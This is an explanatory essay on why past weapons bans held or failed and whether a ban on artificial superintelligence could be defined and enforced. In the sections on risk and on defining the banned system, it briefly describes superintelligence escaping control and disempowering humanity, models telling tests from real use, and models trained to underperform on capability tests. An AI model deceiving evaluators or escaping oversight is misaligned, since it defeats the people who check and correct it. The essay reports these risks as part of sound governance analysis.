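# What it takes to ban a technology, and whether advanced AI could be banned

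## What a ban is and how to tell whether it worked

A technology ban is a rule, with no planned end date, that forbids developing, making, holding or using a technology. Governments have banned poison gas, blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines and, in Italy, nuclear power. Some bans have held for decades, but states have broken others in secret, and a few collapsed once a war made the banned weapon worth having.

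Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would be pre-emptive, meaning that governments would agree to it before the technology exists or is in wide use. Whether it could work depends on questions that every ban raises: what exactly it prohibits, what users give up, who has to agree, how anyone checks compliance, what happens to violators, and how the rule stays effective as the technology changes.

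### Kinds of restriction

People use the word "ban" for rules that do different things. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A rule that ends when such conditions are met is a moratorium, or pause. The difference matters because somebody has to decide when the conditions are met, and everyone waiting has a reason to keep their staff and equipment ready.

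Restrictions also differ in which stage of a technology's life they target. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms agreements by stage, and the same sorting works for civilian technologies.

| Restriction | What it does | Where it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation rule | Keeps the underlying technology from those who lack it | Access to materials and know-how, before development | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
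| Ban | Forbids the technology, with no planned end | Development, production and possession, usually use as well | 1997 landmine treaty |
| Moratorium | Forbids it until a date or a stated condition | Any stage | The 2025 call for a halt to superintelligence |
| Phase-out | Withdraws by stages something already in wide use | Production and use | Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear power stations |
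| Cap on numbers | Allows production and limits the quantity | Production and possession | 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, on warships |
| Rule on use only | Lets owners keep the technology and forbids some or all uses | Use | 1925 Geneva Protocol, on gas |

A ban that applies at a later stage, such as use rather than development, leaves more of the technology available to anyone who decides to break it. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let states keep their stockpiles. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that they would no longer be bound by it if another state violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned developing, making or keeping chemical weapons.

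Rules that also cover research have a different fault. They can stop people from finding out whether the technology is dangerous. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes this happening with solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is partly because they block the experiments.

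The stages are hard to tell apart with AI. A company can train a powerful system and use it internally without selling it, so a rule limited to sale or public use could fail to cover the most advanced systems.

### What counts as success

A treaty with many signatures can still fail. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as a success when states hold back from developing a weapon, limit how many they build or how they deploy it, or refrain from using it. Success by that measure is a matter of degree. The ban on chemical weapons is among the more successful ones because most states have kept to it, even though Syria's government gassed its own people. Other agreements work for a time and then collapse when the technology or the politics changes.

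A ban's legal form seems to matter little. States bombed undefended cities in the Second World War in breach of binding treaties. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985, has no legal force, but its members have complied with its restrictions on exporting the technology for making chemical and biological weapons. Which states join matters a good deal. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

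A ban works to the extent that those who would otherwise have built or used the technology hold back. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the ban, and much of the disagreement about whether past bans worked comes from different guesses about this.

How many violations a ban can tolerate depends on the technology. Korzekwa points out that most past risks grew with the amount built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restrictions on AI would have to hold better than those on nuclear power have.

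### The dispute over the historical record

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argues that "prohibitions are in effect postponements", because a technology that one country bans thrives in another and eventually comes back. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his website The Technium, he looked for every large-scale prohibition of the last thousand years, meaning an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group. He found about 40. A handful lasted a century or more. Ming China's ban on exploration ships lasted three centuries, a ban on silk reeling in Italy lasted two, and the shoguns' ban on guns in Japan lasted one. Later prohibitions were shorter.

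The chart behind this argument is flawed because Kelly plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, but included only bans that had already ended. A ban that began forty years before the count could appear only if it had lasted less than forty years, while one from 1500 could appear with a duration of centuries. Bans would therefore seem to get shorter towards the present even if they were as durable as ever. Excluding bans still in force, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, also removes the cases that would count against him. Kelly's claim is more limited than his title suggests. He treats whether bans work while they last as a much harder question, and he allows that a delay can be worth having if a better replacement turns up in the meantime.

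Historians have a more basic objection, which is that technology has no intentions of its own. Kelly's 2010 book *What Technology Wants* treats technology as a whole as having them. A 2011 review in American Scientist replied that historians of technology would almost unanimously disagree, since a machine is inert until people decide whether and how to use it. On that view, a technology spreads through a long series of human decisions, and a ban is another of those decisions.

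The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reads the record differently. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that states or companies delayed or dropped, many of which looked inevitable at the time. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never carried out. Maas suspects that even a long list is an undercount, because people remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, while designs that nobody built get little mention, if any record of them survives.

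Kelly and Maas count partly different things. Kelly counts official prohibitions, while Maas counts any decision to hold back, whatever the reason, so prohibitions can be rare even if restraint is common. Some of the reasons had little to do with danger. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles, and cost helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Both lists are also rough. Maas puts the length of the Japanese firearms ban at 250 years in a Verfassungsblog essay, while Kelly puts it at a century. Maas's cases are good evidence that not every promising technology gets built, but weaker evidence that a formal ban would hold against people who badly want what it forbids.

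### Useless technologies and unbuilt ones

Useless technologies are easy to give up, so any list of successful bans will include many that few people wanted. Scharre and Lamberth find that many successful arms agreements concern weapons that were not particularly effective. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with past arms control, makes the same point about chemical and biological weapons, which are unreliable and hard to control. But it rates AI's value to both armies and companies as extreme. Even if states stopped competing over military AI, commercial competition would keep driving development.

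One way round this problem is to look only at technologies that somebody had strong reasons to want. The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, an actor must have had grounds to expect a substantial gain from a technology and then passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Korzekwa summarises the first three case studies:

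- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in avoided warming, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the research.
- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. In the United States, safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant by a factor of ten.
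- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These sums are rough estimates, but they strongly suggest that societies sometimes give up valuable technologies. The biggest doubt, which Korzekwa raises himself, is whether any particular person or company had a strong incentive to pursue them. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which helps everyone a little but doesn't make anyone rich. AI companies expect to keep a large share of the gains from AI, which makes it harder to ban. The sample is also very small. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which AI Impacts last updated in 2023, listed eleven more candidates that the group had not investigated,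 from ozone-destroying chemicals to human genetic engineering.

Unbuilt technologies distort the count in the other direction, because restraint that works early leaves little evidence. The cases that do turn up are hard to interpret. In a few of Maas's cases, the deciding factor seems to have been fear of the risks, a treaty commitment or public pressure. Observers tend to assume instead that an abandoned weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it, which is sometimes true. Secrecy can also make a ban look more successful than it is, as it did for years when the Soviet Union kept up research on biological weapons after joining the 1972 convention.

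Maas does not expect AI to be an easy case. Projects that states dropped on their own often needed long development with no profitable product along the way, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. These conditions are weak or missing for AI because of how developers build and sell it.

### How advanced AI is made, and by whom

Nearly all leading AI systems rely on deep learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Engineers set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and give each connection a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The weights store what the model has learned. A modern model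 has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues, and nobody can work out from them with any certainty why the model made a particular choice.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers first train it on a very large body of data, then refine it in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer. A rule that covered only the initial training run would miss much of this progress.

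Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need more than a century to train the model. Developers use thousands of chips at once. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

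The finished weights, by contrast, are a file. Some developers keep theirs private and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and run. The developer cannot recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, and the Chinese company Moonshot is close to them. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means people can download it and run it on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the scores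 of private ones, and on 3 December put Kimi 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. If a ban stopped the leading companies tomorrow, models only a few months behind theirs would already be on computers around the world.

### Why some people want superintelligence prohibited

The main fear is loss of control. Training shapes how a model behaves, but developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue that developers are not on track to solve it in time. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, and might cause human extinction as a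 side effect of pursuing them. They also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems. That could take AI far past human ability within months or a few years, and leave little time to correct mistakes.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%. These are informed guesses with no track record to check them against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems then lacked the capabilities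 to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas and had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Someone who doubts the extinction argument might still want a halt because they worry about mass unemployment, new biological weapons or governments using AI to entrench their power. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that it would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. Supporters reply that a ban could be narrow. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could keep today's chatbots, and that medical AI could be exempt if it had adequate oversight and did not become dangerously general.

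The main proposals are the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, MIRI's draft international agreement, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in Britain, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the United States. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes the British bill, which is now before Parliament. The American act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI.

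## What past weapons bans that held have in common

Most of the evidence on giving up technologies comes from weapons, because rulers and governments have tried to ban them for centuries. Three studies compare these attempts to explain why some held. Their main finding is that states seldom give up a weapon that works well and has no substitute. The most recent study also finds that a simple ban on a whole weapon tends to hold better than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others.

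### Three explanations of success

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, went through the history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs. Watts, a law professor, names six features of a weapon that affect whether states will accept limits on it:

- Effectiveness: states rarely give up a weapon that reaches targets nothing else can reach, or that could win a war.
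- Novelty: the record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from the air, but resisted them for submarines.
- Deployment: a weapon that armies already own in large numbers is harder to ban.
- Medical compatibility: weapons that cause wounds field hospitals can treat, such as ordinary bullets, usually escape regulation. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect did not.
- Disruptiveness: powerful states often try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and they nearly always fail.
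- Notoriety: public disgust makes a ban more likely, whether it is spontaneous or the work of campaigners.

Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh all of these.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) looks only at bans and lists eight qualities that help them succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, strikes soldiers and civilians alike, works poorly, or has a substitute. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier rules on something similar, public concern, and commitment from enough of the states that matter. Crootof does not rank the eight, but she notes that in most failed bans, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do the same job.

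Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and divide the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want the ban, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness. Horribleness includes suffering, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order or starting an arms race. Feasibility is whether a ban can work if states want it. That depends on how clear the line is between what is banned and what is allowed, whether states can comply, whether they can check on each other, and how many must agree.

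Watts puts a weapon's effectiveness first, as do Scharre and Lamberth. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them because they are so powerful. But effectiveness doesn't settle every case. Most states have given up gas, even though it has some military value. Even when it kills nobody, it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight.

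The studies disagree about whether bans on disruptive weapons can hold. Watts thinks rulers who ban a weapon to protect their own power almost always lose. But Scharre and Lamberth count the Japanese shoguns' restrictions on firearms as a success, and the motive was political control.

They also differ over rules on how weapons are used. Watts finds that states will sometimes agree to limit their use of a common weapon when they would refuse to ban it. Scharre and Lamberth find that such limits tend to collapse in war. Both can be right, since states find a rule on use easier to accept than a ban but harder to keep. Complicated rules have worked in some treaties, such as the American and Soviet limits on missiles, but those treaties involved only two countries and applied in peacetime.

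### The ban on blinding lasers

The table applies the main factors to one ban that held and two sets of limits that failed.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Bombing of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest | High | Commanders expected it to be high |
| Substitute | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | None as stealthy | None with the same reach |
| Clarity of the rule | High | High on paper, blurred by armed merchant ships | Low |
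| Ability to comply | Easy | Only by giving up stealth | Poor, because bombing was inaccurate |
| Result | Held | Collapsed in both world wars | Collapsed in 1940 |

In 1995, states added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or hit people indiscriminately. The protocol forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. No army had used one in combat, but the technology was nearly ready. Watts cites reports that the US Army was developing at least ten laser weapons, though they seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical equipment. By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties and no recorded violations. Crootof suggests that it may be the most successful weapons ban ever.

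States gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers. Armies can still use lasers to aim weapons, damage equipment and even kill people. They can also dazzle people temporarily, as American troops in Iraq did in 2006 to drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. An army doesn't break the rule if a laser aimed at equipment happens to blind someone. The convention has no formal system for checking compliance, but the laser ban has held, probably because nobody has much reason to cheat.

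The ban on blinding lasers is still some evidence that states will give up a weapon with real uses. Scharre and Lamberth point out that blinding enemy soldiers would have had military value and that many armies could have built the lasers. The ban's moral logic is odd, since an army may kill a soldier with a laser but may not set out to blind him.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic have held up the protocol banning blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Crootof disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combines her list with Watts's to get twelve conditions for a successful ban. Many of these favoured the laser ban, and she considers it a poor guide to banning a broad class of weapons that can do things no other weapon can.

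### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after warning it and getting the crew to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 applied this rule to submarines. But a submarine depends on hiding. If it surfaces to give a warning, the merchant ship can ram it or open fire. Submarines also have no room for a captured crew.

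States already knew this from the First World War. Early in that war, German submarines fired warning shots and searched merchant ships before sinking them. Britain armed its merchant ships and assured the United States that they would never fire first, but it ordered the crews to shoot at any submarine that was clearly chasing them. In 1917 Germany declared that it would sink ships without warning.

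The same thing happened faster in the Second World War. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules. Within weeks Germany was allowing exceptions, partly because merchant ships could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

States could at least have obeyed a total ban on submarines. Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and other states replied that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the submarine itself. Britain's motives probably weakened its case, since it had a great surface fleet and depended on shipping, and so stood to gain more than most from a ban.

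The limits on bombing failed mainly because they were vague. In 1899, states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and 24 ratified it. By the time it came up for renewal in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown, and France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the new version. Later rules tried to protect civilians while allowing attacks on military targets. A 1923 draft barred aircraft from attacking a target if they could hit it only by bombing civilians indiscriminately, but set a looser standard near the front line. States never adopted the draft, and it would have been hard to follow because bombing was very inaccurate and the factories and railway stations worth hitting were in cities.

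In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the existing law protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and at first allowed attacks only on military targets there.

Mistakes weakened that restraint as much as decisions did. A German raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths, and Britain responded by bombing industrial targets in German cities. On 24 August 1940, German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany began the Blitz.

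Neither country used poison gas on the other, though both could have. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can't negotiate need a limit that each expects the other to recognise, which he called a focal point. "No gas" works as a limit because it avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and against whom. Bombing was already a matter of degree, so a lost bomber crew could break a limit by accident. Leaders could also keep gas locked in central stores, while junior officers made decisions about bombing every night.

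The comparison doesn't prove that clarity made the difference, because by 1939 both sides also believed that gas would not change the outcome of a battle, whereas many air commanders expected bombing to win the war. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force, had claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect, apparently with no evidence. He was wrong, and civilian morale held up. Whether a ban holds seems to depend on how useful commanders think the weapon will be when they have to decide whether to use it.

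### The record in numbers

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter smaller bombs.

| Their verdict | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful | 16 |
| Generally or largely successful, with exceptions | 8 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Worked during the Cold War, then collapsed | 3 |
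| Mixed or partial success, or overtaken by technology | 5 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 mostly worked. That is better than the famous failures would suggest.

The kind of rule seems to matter. All four treaties that banned developing, producing, stockpiling and using a weapon were generally successful. Bans on use that let states keep the weapon were wholly or largely successful in seven of the thirteen cases with known results. Of the three rules that regulated how states could use a weapon, two failed and one had mixed results.

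These groups are small, and the labels are debatable. For example, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities counts as a ban on use, even though it left states free to bomb every other city. Some of the successes also required states to give up little. Four of the sixteen banned weapons on the moon, in Antarctica or on the seabed, or weapons of mass destruction in space, and few states had much use for weapons in those places.

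The three agreements that collapsed after the Cold War show why the number of states matters. A deal between two rivals had worked while they were the only powers that counted. But the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran, which were never part of the treaty, and Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not restrict China.

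### Weaknesses of the method

All these lists are easier to apply to past bans than to future ones. Crootof draws her eight qualities from nine kinds of weapon, which is too few to tell which qualities matter. The laser ban had so many advantages that we can't tell from it which were necessary. The 44 attempts are not independent, since chemical weapons alone account for four. Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they use many of the same cases and the latest one builds on the other two.

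A bigger problem is that scholars judge a weapon's effectiveness in hindsight. In 1915 the armies on the Western Front didn't know whether gas would break the stalemate. They learned by using it that it wouldn't, and a scholar writing a century later can record gas as an ineffective weapon that was easy to ban. Nobody can be sure how effective a new technology will be, so the most important factor is hard to judge while a pre-emptive ban is still possible.

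The disgust that seems to explain a ban may also be partly a result of it. Crootof notes that military manuals now describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, not because a treaty bans them. Watts admits a similar difficulty with deployment. States tend not to deploy weapons that plainly break the laws of war, which would make those weapons look easy to ban.

Judgements of success also vary. Scharre and Lamberth rate the cluster munitions treaty as generally successful, even though they report that Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have kept using the weapons. In 2015 Crootof thought it was too early to tell, partly because China, Russia and the United States had not joined.

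Finally, all the cases are weapons. Companies and consumers usually don't miss a weapon that an army has given up, even if the army does. The studies therefore provide little evidence about banning technologies that millions of people want to buy.

### How failed rules can help later ones

Judging each rule separately may be too harsh on early attempts, because later rules build on them. In 1868, nineteen states renounced small exploding bullets before armies had used them widely, and condemned weapons that cause needless suffering. New bullets that expanded in the body without exploding soon fell outside the ban. States banned those in 1899, partly because they resembled the exploding kind. The US military still checks every new bullet against the 1868 principle on needless suffering.

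Even failed weapons rules can help later campaigns. No country ratified the 1923 draft rules on bombing, but the League of Nations regularly cited them, and in 1977 a protocol to the Geneva Conventions put limits on bombing into binding law. The 1980 rules on where armies could lay landmines failed so badly that campaigners pushed for a complete ban and got one in 1997. Old rules are especially useful to people who want to ban a weapon before it exists, because these campaigners have no victims to point to. Those who opposed blinding lasers compared them to poison gas, which was already banned.

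This argument is hard to disprove, since almost any successful ban followed some earlier rule. Submarines are a counterexample, because decades of rules never led to a ban. Crootof points out that an earlier rule has little effect once the technology becomes more useful, as happened when aeroplanes replaced balloons.

The delay between a failed rule and a better one can also be terrible. Warsaw, London, Hamburg and Hiroshima were all bombed in the 78 years between the balloon ban and the 1977 protocol. Learning from failed rules makes sense if the world can survive the failures, and people who want to ban superintelligence fear that the world would not survive a failure there.

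### What carries over to AI

Some factors, such as whether a field hospital can treat the wounds a weapon causes, have no obvious equivalent for a general-purpose technology like AI. Others do apply to AI, but whether they suggest a ban would hold depends on what the ban would cover.

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, and that agreeing to "no AI" would be like states in the late nineteenth century agreeing to "no industrialization". But states at that time did limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, without giving up the chemistry behind them. On this view, narrow bans on particular uses of AI have a better chance. A ban on superintelligence is neither clearly broad nor clearly narrow. It would cover much less than all AI, but it would forbid a general ability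 that developers would probably reach with the same chips and methods they use for permitted systems.

AI's expected military effectiveness is the biggest obstacle to a ban. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armies' high hopes for AI may make them reluctant to accept limits, even where those hopes are exaggerated. Watts argues that gas and germs have low military value partly because they can blow back on the side that releases them. If governments came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, they might see it the same way and have a selfish reason to want a ban. Many governments and developers don't see it that way now.

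Superintelligence has not been deployed, which should make a ban easier because no army or company would have to give it up. Public concern should help a little, though Crootof calls it "far from decisive" because decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons have not produced a ban that the nuclear powers accept.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and when one actor's defection gives others a reason to defect. The small number of leading AI companies makes an agreement easier to imagine, but the spread of open-weight models would make it harder to keep.

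Reciprocity may be the hardest of these features to apply to superintelligence. Britain and Germany held back from using gas partly because each could retaliate in kind. Retaliating in kind against a superintelligence would mean building another one. That might come too late if the first gave its owner a decisive lead, and it would only add to the danger if nobody could control either. States would therefore need to catch a violation while the system was still in development. That is difficult with software because Scharre and Lamberth point out that a smart missile and a dumb one can look identical from the outside, and a state could change the code after inspectors left.

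## Defining what is forbidden

If states have to catch a forbidden AI system during development, the rule has to describe something an inspector or court can recognise at that stage. It also has to leave developers no easy way to build much the same thing under another description. Treaty drafters faced both problems with poison gas, which states tried to define three times between 1899 and 1993.

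### How three treaties defined poison gas

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. That wording covered little besides artillery shells filled with gas. In October 1914, German gunners at Neuve-Chapelle in France fired shells that held an irritant powder along with ordinary shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their sole object. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from more than 5,000 steel cylinders, which were not projectiles, and let the wind carry it into the French trenches.

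Germany's defenders relied on that wording, but their argument was weak because another Hague rule already forbade poison in war. Britain condemned the attack, then released gas from its own cylinders at Loos in September. The loophole probably didn't cause gas warfare, since by 1916 both sides were also firing gas shells that the declaration plainly covered. But it gave Germany a legal excuse for the first large attack, and the rule had little force afterward.

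The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by covering gas however an army delivers it, as well as similar liquids and materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was harder to draft because it also bans production, and industry needs many of the chemicals. For example, chlorine disinfects drinking water, and phosgene, which killed far more soldiers than chlorine did, is used to make plastics.

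The convention therefore defines the weapon by its purpose. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and holds only the types and amounts that fit that purpose. Inspectors can check, for example, whether a state holds more nerve agent than it needs to test masks. The convention also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, but the ban covers toxic chemicals that are not on the lists too. When attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, they used a nerve agent from a family that was not listed. It still counted as a chemical weapon, and the parties agreed the next year to add the family to the lists.

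A purpose test suits AI less well. Companies that want to build superintelligence say they want it for medicine and science, and the people who want a ban mostly fear harm that nobody intends. A rule against building superintelligence for bad purposes would miss nearly all the cases those people worry about. The convention's structure is easier to copy. It combines a broad prohibition with separate lists that officials can lengthen as they learn more, and the British bill on superintelligence works similarly.

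### Four kinds of line

Drafters can define a forbidden AI system by its potential effects, its performance, the inputs used to build it, or the work that produces it.

| What the line depends on | Who can tell, and when | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the system could overpower a government | Possibly nobody, until it tries | Argue that the government's defences would hold |
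| Measured ability: the system beats people at most tasks | Testers, once a trained model exists | Hide abilities, or leave the model weak at some tasks |
| Input: training took more than a set amount of compute | The developer, before training starts; outsiders, if they can monitor the chips | Use better algorithms, or move compute to a stage that the rule doesn't count |
| Activity: AI systems are doing AI research | The company's staff, as it happens; outsiders, if they can see the records | Have people sign off on what the AI decides |

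An outcome line describes what people fear, so a developer can't escape it by choosing an unusual design. But it is hard to find evidence that a system crosses the line. No AI system has ever fought a government for control, so whether one could win is a guess, and the answer depends on the government as well as the system. If a country greatly improved its computer security, a forbidden system might become legal without any change to the system itself.

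Ability is easier to test, but only after training, when the developer may already have broken the ban. Tests can also miss abilities. A developer can train a model to do badly on the relevant questions, and models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Some abilities appear only after testing, when users give the model better tools or more time. If the ban covers models that are "better than people", its drafters also have to choose which people. A model may do better than the average adult on tax law questions but worse than a tax lawyer.

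Compute is the easiest to count. The American bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for some of its rules, and MIRI's draft agreement also relies on compute thresholds. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A developer can calculate this before starting, and so could a government that tracks large groups of chips.

But compute is only an indirect measure of capability, because the same amount can train a more capable model each year. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of 10²⁵ operations to train and was roughly level with OpenAI's best public reasoning model when it came out. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year, then after three years a developer could stay just under the threshold and still train a model that would once have taken almost 8 × 10²⁵ operations. In *Why a research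 ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single paper in 2017 described the algorithm behind today's language models. They fear that more such breakthroughs could make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, where limits on chips would be far more intrusive and would fail sooner. They therefore want to ban research into more efficient algorithms as well.

A rule about activities can apply earliest, before the dangerous system exists. Its weakness is that AI research has no clear boundary. An engineer who asks a chatbot to find a bug in training code is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose models design and run their own experiments for a week. Whoever writes the rule has to decide where between these two cases the offence begins.

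### The American bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition is based on ability and covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or at most tasks. The second is based on outcome and covers a system that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and then carry out the plan. The bill would ban any system that meets either definition.

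The sponsors raised the threshold of ability in their definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, published three weeks before the bill was introduced, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported a definition based on exceeding human ability. The earlier wording would also have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals people. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the summary came out, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

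A separate part of the bill defines "advanced" AI by compute, as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Work on these systems would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules.

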